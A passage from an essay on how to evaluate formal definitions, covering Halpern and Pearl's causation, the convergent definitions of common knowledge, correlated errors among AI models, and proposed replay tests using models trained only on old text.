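This freedom can make a verdict nearly meaningless. Halpern constructs a series of ever more detailed models, each consistent with the one before, in which the answer to "did A cause B?" alternates endlessly between no and yes. He can rule this out, but only if someone supplies a ranking of situations by how normal they are. He then ignores suppositions less normal than what actually happened, so more detail can turn a yes into a no but never turn it back.

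In *Causes and Explanations*, which contains the 2005 version, Halpern and Pearl regard the dependence on a model as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model better represents the situation, something lawyers already argue about. Halpern and Pearl also anticipate the objection that a variable for whose rock hit the bottle builds the desired answer into the problem. They reply with a second model that records only when someone throws and when the bottle is hit or shattered, not whose rock hit it. Suzy's throw is still a cause in this model and Billy's isn't, which answers the objection well for that story.

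Halpern and Pearl's treatment of the Fred's finger example is less convincing. A machine at the factory cuts off Fred's finger, surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works. If the model includes the possibility that a loan shark was waiting outside to cut the finger off and throw it away, the definition counts the accident as a cause of Fred's having a working finger, because it would have kept Fred out of the loan shark's reach. It does so even though no loan shark was there. Halpern and Pearl fix this by letting the modeller exclude some situations as too far-fetched, and they think she can be asked to defend that choice. But if she makes it after seeing which verdict is wrong, she can often get the right verdict from a bad definition too, so the example is a very weak test of the definition.

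According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, forty years of intense discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind, and many refinements have appeared recently. Some critics blame the method, including Clark Glymour and eight co-authors, who argued in 2010 that philosophers were generalizing from intuitions about a minute fraction of the possible cases. Counting the cases supports their claim. Five people voting yes or no can vote in 32 ways, so there are 2³², or more than four billion, possible rules for turning their votes into a decision, and philosophers have intuitions about only a handful of them.

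Halpern accepts part of the criticism. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the "right" one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. This is close to Carnap's view, but it leaves open how much sorting examples correctly should count in a definition's favor.

### What a pass is worth

Failing a clear case can be strong evidence against a definition, while passing one is usually weaker evidence for it. If a definition of deception implied that a stopped clock deceives everyone who misreads the time, most people would rightly reject it or demand a repair. Suppose that a faithful definition sorts 95% of new, clear cases correctly, and that a definition of a different but mostly overlapping concept sorts 80% correctly. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, in favour of faithfulness. Each failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.20,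 or 0.25, which counts against it. It takes about eight passes to offset one failure, and ten passes with no failures multiply the odds of faithfulness by only 5.6. Noisy raters bring all of these ratios closer to 1.

The calculation assumes that the cases are new to the definition's author. This matters more for a large language model than it did for Halpern, because the model's training data probably includes the Suzy and Billy example many times. Its definition of causation will very likely give the right answer about that example whether or not the definition is faithful. A fairer test would use cases written by people who hadn't seen the definition, with the variables fixed before anyone worked out the verdicts. Some definitions of deception also use causal models like Halpern and Pearl's, so tests of them would need to fix the variables in advance too.

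### When a definition may overrule a case

When a definition conflicts with intuition about a case, the definition may still be right. Carnap, for example, accepted that biologists had stopped calling whales fish. Halpern's 2015 definition of causation conflicts with intuition when lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. Most people would call each of them a cause. Under Halpern's definition, only the two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern thinks this departure is arguably an advantage, because it distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match. He also relates his terms to ordinary usage by explaining that what people call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense.

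A harder example involves two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version of the definition, only A's dumping is a cause, and B's isn't even part of one. Stopping B alone would have changed nothing, so this is the right answer for an engineer who wants to know which company could have saved the fish by not dumping, even if B intuitively seems partly responsible. But Halpern notes that for legal purposes we typically want to treat B as a contributor too. He suggests handling this with a separate measure of blame, which takes into account what B knew about how much others were dumping.

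If defenders of a definition could overrule any awkward case, examples would no longer test it. A reasonable precaution is to agree beforehand on a few cases that a definition must classify correctly. For causation, these would surely include Suzy and Billy. Contested cases can be left open and decided by whichever definition is adopted. Drucker and Mahowald's raters split three ways over the mother and the milk, so a definition of accusing could classify that case either way without being wrong.

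## Independent convergence: how three fields formalized common knowledge

Passing tests on examples is weak evidence for a definition, partly because its author usually knows the examples. Agreement between authors who didn't know each other's work avoids that problem. If several people working on different problems arrive at equivalent definitions, the definitions are less likely to reflect one person's taste or one field's habits. Common knowledge is often treated as an example of this.

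In 1978, the philosopher Jane Heal illustrated the informal concept of common knowledge with two dinners. *Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) uses her example to distinguish this concept from the formal one. At one dinner, a loud quarrel breaks out at the next table, and you catch your companion's eye and grimace. At the other, you drop a piece of potato, try to retrieve it discreetly and hope your companion hasn't noticed. She has, but pretends she hasn't. Both of you know what happened in each case, but only the quarrel is out in the open, and this openness is the concept to be formalized.

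*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses a puzzle that shows why common knowledge matters. A father tells his children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that theirs is muddy. The children see each other's foreheads but not their own. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, both answer no the first time and yes the second. Each could already see a muddy forehead, so the father told them nothing new about the mud. But Alice had thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud, so she hadn't known that Bob knew anyone was muddy. After the announcement she does know, so she can infer from his first "no" that he sees mud on her. Three muddy children need a third level of knowledge about knowledge, and k muddy children need k levels.

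### What each author needed the concept for

David Lewis wanted to explain conventions, including those of language. In *Convention* (1969), he argued that a convention solves a coordination problem and that people follow it because they expect each other to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a department store and will meet only if they search the same floor. Suppose both go to the second floor, each thinking that the other goes there mindlessly. They meet, but Lewis wouldn't call this a convention, because each is wrong about the other. If each realizes that the other is choosing rationally, but wrongly thinks that the other takes them for an automaton, they are still wrong, now about each other's beliefs. The same kind of mistake can occur at any higher level, so no fixed number of levels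 of correct beliefs is enough for a convention.

This seems to require infinitely many beliefs. Lewis's way out was to speak of reasons to believe, which people can have without drawing every conclusion, and to find a short list of conditions that generates all the levels. Let A be something publicly evident, such as an announcement that everyone hears. E is common knowledge on the basis of A if

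1. everyone has reason to believe that A happened;
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A happened;
3. A indicates E to everyone.

"A indicates E to Liz" means that if Liz had reason to believe A, this would give her reason to believe E. Lewis also assumed that people share standards of reasoning and know that they do. Liz therefore has reason to believe that Robert has reason to believe A, and that A indicates E to him as it does to her. So she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe E. Repeating this step yields every further level.

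Stephen Schiffer's theory of meaning required a speaker's intentions to be open between her and her audience. In 1972 he defined this openness as an endless hierarchy in which everyone knows E, everyone knows that everyone knows E, and so on. He stated the definition in epistemic logic, the formal study of statements about knowledge, using vocabulary from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book. The sociologist Morris Friedell worked on the idea before either philosopher. His 1967 technical report, which he published as a paper in 1969, contains what the Stanford entry considers the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge.

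Economists came to the concept by studying disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann asked whether two people who start with the same probabilities but then receive different information can knowingly end up with different probabilities. He represented each person's information as a partition, which divides the possible states of the world into cells. A person can tell which cell the actual state is in, but can't distinguish between the states inside it.

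Joseph Halpern, co-author of the definitions of causation discussed earlier, and Yoram Moses were working on networks of computers. They published a first version of their paper in 1984. Engineers would say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it "knows" that its message arrived, and Halpern and Moses wanted to make such remarks exact. In their main definition, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation the processor can't distinguish from the actual one. They define common knowledge as the infinite hierarchy, but also describe it as a fixed point, meaning a state X that satisfies

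X = everyone knows (E and X)

Halpern and Moses think this circular definition is closer to how common knowledge arises. The muddy children enter a situation in which everyone knows that there is mud and that they are all in this situation, rather than learning infinitely many facts separately. An impossible state also satisfies the equation, so Halpern and Moses take the greatest fixed point, the solution that all the others imply. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had informally proposed a similar definition in 1977, and the logician Jon Barwise later made it precise.

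### One die roll, four definitions

Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die. They tell Ann only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and they tell Bob only whether it is a 4. Both know these rules. Ann's information divides the four possible states into the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's divides them into {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Let E be the event {1, 2, 3}, meaning that the number isn't 4. A person knows E if their cell containing the number rolled lies entirely inside E.

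The die shows 1. Ann's cell is {1, 2} and Bob's is {1, 2, 3}, so both know E. Ann also knows that Bob knows it, because he would know it in state 2 as well. But Bob can't rule out state 3, where Ann's cell would be {3, 4} and she wouldn't know E. So Bob doesn't know that Ann knows E, and the hierarchy fails at the second level.

Aumann's definition gives the same answer without going through the levels. Two states are linked if at least one person can't tell them apart, and all the states connected by a chain of links form a group. Bob's information links 1, 2 and 3, and Ann's links 3 to 4, so all four states form one group. These groups are the cells of the meet of the two partitions. An event is common knowledge if the meet's cell at the actual state lies inside the event. Here that cell includes 4, so E isn't common knowledge.

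To find the greatest fixed point, we start with X as the set of all four states and compute the states where everyone knows E and X, which gives {1, 2}. We then replace X with {1, 2} and compute again. Bob never knows that the state is in {1, 2}, so the result is the empty set, and E is not common knowledge in any state.

Lewis's conditions, translated into sets, require an event that holds in state 1 and that everyone knows whenever it holds. An event that includes 1 must also include 2 and 3, because Bob can't tell them from 1, and then 4, because Ann can't tell it from 3. The only such event is the whole set, which leaves open whether the number is a 4.

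If Ann could also tell 3 from 4, the link between them would be removed, {1, 2, 3} would become a cell of the meet, and E would be common knowledge when the die shows 1. But Ann's information about a roll of 1 would be the same as before, so common knowledge depends partly on what people would have known in situations that didn't occur.

### Agreeing to disagree, and the two generals

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those updated probabilities are equal. To prove this, let M be the cell of the meet that contains the actual state. M is a union of cells of Ann's partition, and because her probability q is common knowledge, it is the same in each of them. So the probability of the event given M is also q. By the same reasoning, it is also Bob's probability r, so q = r.

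As the die example shows, two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. If the fair die shows 1, Ann gives the event {1, 4} probability 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Bob knows Ann's probability because she would say 1/2 in either of her cells. Ann knows Bob's because he would say 1/3 in both states she considers possible.

Suppose they now take turns announcing their probabilities. Bob announces 1/3, which rules out state 4, because he would have announced 1 there. Ann then announces 1/2, which rules out state 3, because with state 4 excluded, she would have announced 0 there. Bob is left with states 1 and 2, so he changes his probability to 1/2. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such exchanges end in agreement.

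When people openly disagree, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. They may have started with different priors, for example, or their probabilities may not be common knowledge. Partitions are less essential to the result. Samet later extended it to people whose information doesn't form a partition because they sometimes don't know that they don't know something.

The other famous result concerns two generals, A and B, camped on opposite hills. They win if they attack together, and either loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. If A sends "Let's attack at dawn", he won't attack until he knows that B received it. B sends an acknowledgement, but won't attack until he knows that it arrived, and so on.

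Halpern and Moses prove in two steps that the generals can never attack. They first prove that whenever the generals attack, the attack is common knowledge. A correct plan never has one general attack alone, so a general who attacks knows that both are attacking. So whenever both attack, both know it, and every further level of knowledge follows.

Second, when any message might be lost, the messages that do arrive add nothing to what is common knowledge. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it got through, so its loss wouldn't change what he knows. A fact is common knowledge for the whole group or for none of it, so the loss wouldn't change what is common knowledge either. Removing the messages one at a time leads back to the case in which none arrived, where the generals have no plan and nobody attacks.

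Yechiam Yemini and Danny Cohen had already proved in 1979 that the generals cannot coordinate their attack. Their proof made no explicit use of knowledge, and they complained that such arguments were cumbersome without proper tools. *Common knowledge revisited* calls the later proof of this result "knowledge-based". The definition of common knowledge led to a more general theorem and an explanation of why extra acknowledgements don't help, because each adds one level of knowledge and the attack requires all of them.

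### Who had read whom

The Stanford entry describes Schiffer, Aumann and Harman as having "independently" given alternative definitions. Independence is most plausible for Aumann, whose problem, field and mathematics all differed from Lewis's. It is least certain for Schiffer, who was also a philosopher writing about language and published three years after Lewis. He may have worked out the hierarchy himself, but he had the best opportunity to pick up the idea indirectly, so his agreement should count for less as evidence of convergence.

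Few philosophers seem to have read Friedell's work. The 2007 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credited Lewis with the first explicit analysis, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Common Knowledge* thank three colleagues for pointing out Friedell's paper. If specialists could miss the paper for decades, it probably didn't influence Lewis in 1969 or Aumann in 1976, though this evidence is only circumstantial.

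Halpern and Moses did not formalize common knowledge independently. Their 1990 paper cites Aumann, and their graph of situations that a processor can't distinguish works like the links between die rolls. They took their version of the muddy children puzzle from Barwise. They also cite a 1981 paper by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, which drew on Lewis and Schiffer. Halpern and Moses's work therefore shows that the definition was useful for a new problem, which is a different kind of evidence than a separate discovery would be.

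Even researchers who hadn't read each other shared some sources. Lewis took the idea of a coordination problem from Thomas Schelling's 1960 book, which had already described people predicting each other's predictions without end. Robert Nozick had described common knowledge in his 1963 dissertation. J. E. Littlewood published a puzzle similar to the muddy children puzzle in 1953 and remarked that it was already well known. People have to share a target concept before they can converge on a definition of it, so a shared puzzle isn't a problem in itself. But readers who work through this puzzle also learn to count levels of knowledge, which is a large part of the definition. Independence is much harder to establish for AI systems trained on the same texts.

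The equivalences were established at different times. Aumann stated common knowledge as a hierarchy and also gave the partition version, so that link dates from 1976. Halpern and Moses connected the hierarchy to the fixed point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a set-theoretic formulation of Lewis's conditions to Peter Vanderschraaf in 1997, 28 years after *Convention*. In that form, Lewis's conditions provably imply the hierarchy. The reverse also holds in partition models, because the meet's cell can serve as the public event A. But the proof concerns Vanderschraaf's translation, and he had some freedom in how to translate the conditions, much as someone building a causal model has some freedom in choosing its variables.

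### Where the definitions come apart

Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that the translation loses what is distinctive about Lewis's account, which they considered irreconcilable with Aumann's. For Lewis, A indicates E to someone if reason to believe A would *thereby* give them reason to believe E, so indication depends on how the person reasons. The translation replaces this with a relation between sets of states, which leaves out the reasoning. Giacomo Sillari tried in 2005 to restore the distinction between reasons and actual beliefs within a richer model of possible worlds, so the two accounts may be closer than Cubitt and Sugden thought.

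Lewis's account also allows common knowledge of something false. If a prankster sets off a fire alarm, everyone has reason to believe that there is a fire and that everyone else has reason to believe it, so the fire is common knowledge by Lewis's conditions. It can't be common knowledge by Aumann's definition, because nobody can know something false. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate for this reason. His definition seems better for explaining why everyone leaves the building together, but someone who wants to know what the group has actually found out needs Aumann's.

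Barwise disputes that the hierarchy and the fixed point are equivalent. The proof of equivalence assumes that a person who knows each of infinitely many claims also knows all of them taken together. Partition models build in this assumption. Without it, someone might know every level separately but not the whole list, and then the hierarchy would hold without the fixed point. Aviad Heifetz showed in 1999 that the fixed point implies even a hierarchy that continues past every finite level, but that no such hierarchy, however long, implies the fixed point.

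Halpern and Moses found a similar gap when they weakened common knowledge to suit real networks. One of their variants requires only that everyone come to know a fact within some short interval ε of each other. In this variant the fixed point still implies all the levels, but the levels no longer imply the fixed point. They kept the fixed point because it corresponds to actions that processors are certain to perform within ε of each other. The two definitions had agreed in the original setting, so someone who looked only at that setting would have had no reason to prefer the fixed point.

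A different doubt comes from Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989. Two players want to choose action A together in an ordinary state of the world and action B together in a rarer one. If only one of them chooses B, that player loses L, which is larger than the gain M from coordinating correctly. A player who chooses A never loses anything. Only the first player sees the state. If it is the rarer one, her computer emails the second player's computer, which automatically confirms. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

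Suppose the first player's screen shows 1. Either her message went missing, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her message never arrived is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε)

which is more than one half. A second player who has received nothing thinks that the state is probably the ordinary one and chooses A. So the first player probably faces someone choosing A, and since L exceeds M, she chooses A too. Then a second player whose screen shows 1 should do likewise, and the argument climbs through every number. If the first player chooses A in the ordinary state, neither player ever chooses B in equilibrium, even after a hundred messages. With common knowledge of the rare state, they could both choose B.

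Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a player who saw 17 on the screen would hold back, and most people would surely agree. In ordinary terms, a long run of confirmations puts the matter in the open, but under the formal definition it is no better than a short one. Real players may not reason through so many levels. If so, the game's prediction is wrong about how people behave, but the formal definition could still be right about what makes something open.

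Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a less strict definition in the same year, replacing knowledge with belief of probability at least p. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on. Suppose the die is loaded so that 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 0.33 and 4 has probability 0.01. If Ann learns that the number is high, she still gives E a probability of 0.33/0.34, or about 0.97. If the die shows 1, E is then common 0.97-belief, although it still isn't common knowledge.

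Monderer and Samet's version also keeps most of the agreement theorem. If people share a prior and their updated probabilities are common p-belief, those probabilities differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.06 when p is 0.97. In the electronic mail game, the rare state never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because each player thinks their last message probably didn't arrive. So a long finite hierarchy of knowledge can be a poor approximation to common knowledge.

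### Whether anyone ever has it

Halpern and Moses found that, under their own definition, even two computers with a perfectly reliable link may never reach common knowledge. In their example, a message from R2 to D2 arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds. If R2 sends a message without a timestamp, it must wait ε seconds before it knows that D2 has the message. D2 can't tell when that wait began, and R2 has to allow for this as well, so each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the computers never reach it. They could if both read one global clock and R2 put the time in its message.

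In practice no system has perfect timing, and Halpern and Moses prove that even very small uncertainties about timing prevent any new fact from becoming common knowledge. They extend the conclusion to people, since the muddy children may each take in their father's words at a slightly different moment. They then ask whether the definition is wrong or useless, and answer that common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action, which people and computers rarely need, and that they can often safely act as if they had common knowledge. This is a reasonable defence of the definition as an engineering tool, but it is less satisfying as an account of the quarrel in the restaurant, because the quarrel really was in the open.

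In his chapter, Lederman asks whether people ever have common knowledge in the formal sense, and whether it matters much to social life if they do. He dismisses the usual objection, that finite minds can't hold infinitely many beliefs, because he easily holds infinitely many himself. For every number n above zero, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly n times.

In a later paper, *Uncommon Knowledge* (2018), Lederman argued from small differences in perception. Two people look at a mast that is obviously more than a metre tall. If it looks three metres tall to one of them, then for all she knows, it looks slightly shorter to the other. If it did, then for all the other person knew, it would look slightly shorter still to her. After enough of these steps the height falls below a metre, so the two lack common knowledge even that the mast is over a metre tall. The argument requires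 only that nobody can be sure exactly how things look to someone else, which is hard to deny.

The chapter also questions the standard argument for requiring infinitely many levels of knowledge. In an example from Daniel Greco, students win money if they all write down the same US state. If their professor announces that she grew up in Maine, they have an obvious choice. If she whispers it to each student as a secret, they all know it, but it isn't open. She can also whisper to each student that she has told everyone, but that only this student knows she has, and so on to any level. At each level, the fact still seems less open than after an announcement.

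Lederman replies on behalf of someone who thinks four levels are enough. The whispers soon become so convoluted that students may not understand them, or may doubt that the others do. Readers may sense this and correctly judge that the students don't reach the fourth level. Experiments support part of the reply, because people perform at about chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. So the feeling that no finite level is enough could come from difficulty in following the stories.

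### What the agreement supports

The convergence best supports the claim that, roughly, if people were ideal reasoners and had common knowledge that they were, whatever was open between them would also be common knowledge. Lederman says almost every author who has discussed the subject at length accepts this. Few accept the simpler claim that openness and common knowledge are the same for actual people. Lewis, Friedell and Aumann apparently reached the infinite structure separately and for different purposes, so their agreement isn't due to one field's needs.

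The convergence has another possible explanation. Even if four levels were enough for openness, a theorist would probably still have defined it with infinitely many, because stopping at four looks arbitrary and makes the mathematics uglier. If a reviewer thinks convergence is 80% likely when the infinite structure is faithful and 30% likely when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is a little under 3. Counting Schiffer, or Halpern and Moses, as independent discoveries would make the ratio too high.

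The convergence is very weak evidence that these models represent human knowledge correctly, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Aumann and the computer scientists both assumed that people know everything that follows from their information, so they were likely to agree whether or not that assumption is correct. Lewis avoided the assumption by speaking of reasons to believe, and critics dispute that his account is equivalent to the others. The convergence also gives no reason to think that two diners who hear a quarrel have common knowledge of it.

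## Convergence between AI systems, and replay tests

If AI systems from two companies proposed equivalent definitions of deception, they might agree because they learned from much the same text. Their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than the agreement between Lewis and Aumann, which counted as evidence because neither seems to have got the idea from the other.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say there is a 20% chance that the first system's definition is faithful. If it is faithful, a second, independent system proposes an equivalent one with probability 0.6. If it isn't, the second system does so with probability only 0.1, because there are many ways to be wrong. Given that the two agree, the probability that the definition is faithful is

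(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

Now suppose that shared training makes the systems agree half the time even when the definition is unfaithful. The 0.1 becomes 0.5, and the result is

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 23%

The likelihood ratio has fallen from 6 to 1.2, so the agreement is almost no evidence. Shared training would presumably make the systems agree more often on faithful definitions too, but raising that rate from 0.6 to 0.9 brings the probability to only 31%. The result depends most on how often the systems agree when they are wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this for definitions, but researchers have measured it for other tasks.

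### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most right answers. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for shared companies and designs.

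Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and strangers would fall for the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, has a comparison with people. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges they were worth, using the formula

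n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.39, nine models are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

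The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8, so people were more independent, though not fully. But the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so a mistake made by most of them would count as the right answer. The 5.8 figure therefore probably makes people look more independent than they are.

Stronger models don't seem to be more independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The questions' difficulty for smaller models didn't explain this correlation.

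Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, openly available ones. Despite this independence, a small model may add little evidence about whether a strong model is right, because a model too weak to find the concept will rarely agree with the strong one either way.

### Agreement where there is nothing to find

There are far more possible definitions than the four options in a multiple-choice question. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when wrong answers can scatter over a large space, the most common answer may still be right even if the systems' errors are correlated. The argument from convergence would therefore still hold if unfaithful definitions scattered in this way, but there is some reason to doubt that they would.

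Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 requests that have no single right answer, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted the responses into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Responses from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

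Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Using responses shared by Jiang's team, they found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. This doesn't account for all of it, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

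Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the comparison in each metaphor, and these labels are more useful here than the similarity scores. Time was compared to a river in 90% of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, and in 80% of 750 responses from 15 newer ones. Two responses drawn at random from the older set would both mention a river in about 81% of cases (0.9²), even though there is no correct metaphor for time. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up 39% of responses on average, so two random responses would share it in at least 15% of cases on average.

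Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has collected matching human answers, and that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. This is a good objection to the claim that models are less varied than people. It matters less for the calculation above, because agreement between people who all compare time to a river would also be weak evidence. Results for metaphors may not carry over to definitions, and the range from 15% to 81% is too wide to predict the figure for deception. Still, the 0.1 I would assign to independent proposers looks optimistic for current models.

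### Ways to restore independence

Telling models to be original probably isn't enough. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this, the most common idea came up less often, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Changing the fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may not be enough either. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model never used the sandwich comparison, and 48% of its metaphors for time were still rivers. It learned the comparison only when they repeated the example five to seven times. They conclude that models probably acquire these preferences in pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text.

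That suggests that varying the pretraining text is the more promising remedy. For example, developers could train one model without any economics and another without any philosophy, and see whether both reach the same definition. This would be expensive, and each model would still have to be good enough to find anything.

A cheaper design would start the systems from different problems, as Lewis and Aumann did. Researchers could ask one system to analyse bluffing in card games, a second to audit sales calls and a third to explain animal mimicry, without using the word "deception", and then try to prove the resulting definitions equivalent. This removes the influence of a shared request, but the systems might still default to the same mathematics. To measure that effect, researchers could also give them sets of problems that have no concept in common. If the systems produced equivalent definitions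 for 40% of those sets, that would be a reasonable estimate of how often they agree without a shared concept to find.

### Models that have read only old text

A replay test gives a system only what people knew before a discovery and checks whether it makes the discovery. If it does, it agrees with human work it can't have read. *DeepMind CEO* (The Asia Business Daily, February 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether systems can rediscover scientific breakthroughs.

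*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that instructing a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned from later text, so current models can't take a replay test this way. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead restates discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary. A model might still recognize a famous solution from the structure of the problem, so a clean test needs a model that was never trained on the later text.

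Several small "vintage" models of this kind exist. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) presents one with 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, trained on texts from 1800 to 1875. *GPT-1905* has 3.3 billion parameters, and its training text stops just before special relativity. The largest described here is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents it as a model trained on English text from before 1931.

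These models have reproduced very little so far, and none seems to have rediscovered a major theory or a formal framework. Levine and colleagues gave their vintage models example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The developer of GPT-1900, a relative of GPT-1905, trained it to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect conflict with nineteenth-century physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives one version a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation and mentions a better later version. But whoever chose the observations knew which ones had overturned the old physics, and seeing that a theory fails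 is easier than replacing it.

This is poor evidence on whether AI systems can invent frameworks, because the models are weak. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained only on historical text did best when scored by the probability they gave to suitable answers, but couldn't compete with commercial models when writing freely, which a replay test requires. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, using the same design and amount of computing but training it on recent web text. A twin like this can show whether a vintage model's failure is informative. If the twin can't use the definition of common knowledge even after someone explains it, a vintage model of the same size had little chance of inventing that definition.

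### A replay test for common knowledge

The end of 1962 would be a good cutoff, because the training text would include Schelling's book on coordination and Hintikka's on the logic of knowledge, but not Nozick's dissertation of 1963 or Friedell's report of 1967. talkie's training text ends three decades too early, so talkie would have to do considerably more than Lewis did. Levine and colleagues chose that earlier cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to then. Anyone training a model on text up to 1962 would need permission to use many of the later books.

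Later text is hard to keep out of the training data. A book from 1960 may have an introduction from 1980, and a file may carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered for such cases, but talkie can still produce some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. The standard version of GPT-1900 was also trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a version with cleaner training data.

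*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by measuring how surprising descriptions of later events are to the model and by questioning it about those events directly. A model could pass both checks even if its training data included one footnote about Lewis. Testing whether his definition is unsurprising to the model wouldn't show whether the model had seen it, because a sensible definition might also be unsurprising to a model that reasons well. It would be better to test for details that reasoning couldn't supply, such as the names of later authors or the phrases they coined.

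Later knowledge can also enter through fine-tuning. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model, to score talkie's replies, and another current model to converse with it. A judge trained on texts about the concept of common knowledge might reward replies that lean towards that concept, even if nobody intended it to. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use vintage models as the judges, which would remove the problem.

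The prompt can also give away the answer. A prompt with only a weak hint would describe Heal's two dinners and ask how they differ. A stronger hint would add that both people know what happened in each case. Asking whether it is enough for each to know that the other knows would nearly state the hierarchy, and the muddy children puzzle would also be a strong hint. Researchers should start with the weakest hint and record how much help the model needs. They could also take the problem from Schelling's own text, or have the prompts written by people who have never heard of the framework.

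Counting attempts matters for a similar reason. If a philosopher who knows the answer looks through 100 definitions and picks the one that resembles Lewis's, the philosopher has made part of the discovery. The model should therefore have to choose which definition to submit. The researchers should also decide beforehand what counts as a match, since Lewis's definition allows common knowledge of something false and Aumann's doesn't.

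Passing the test would show that a model can produce a framework of this kind, but one success wouldn't show how far to trust its next proposal. For that, researchers would need to repeat the test with many concepts, including some that people have tried and failed to define well. The share of submitted definitions that turned out to be good could then replace the invented 20% in the calculation, at least for similar concepts and models.

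## Theorems: what a proof shows about a definition

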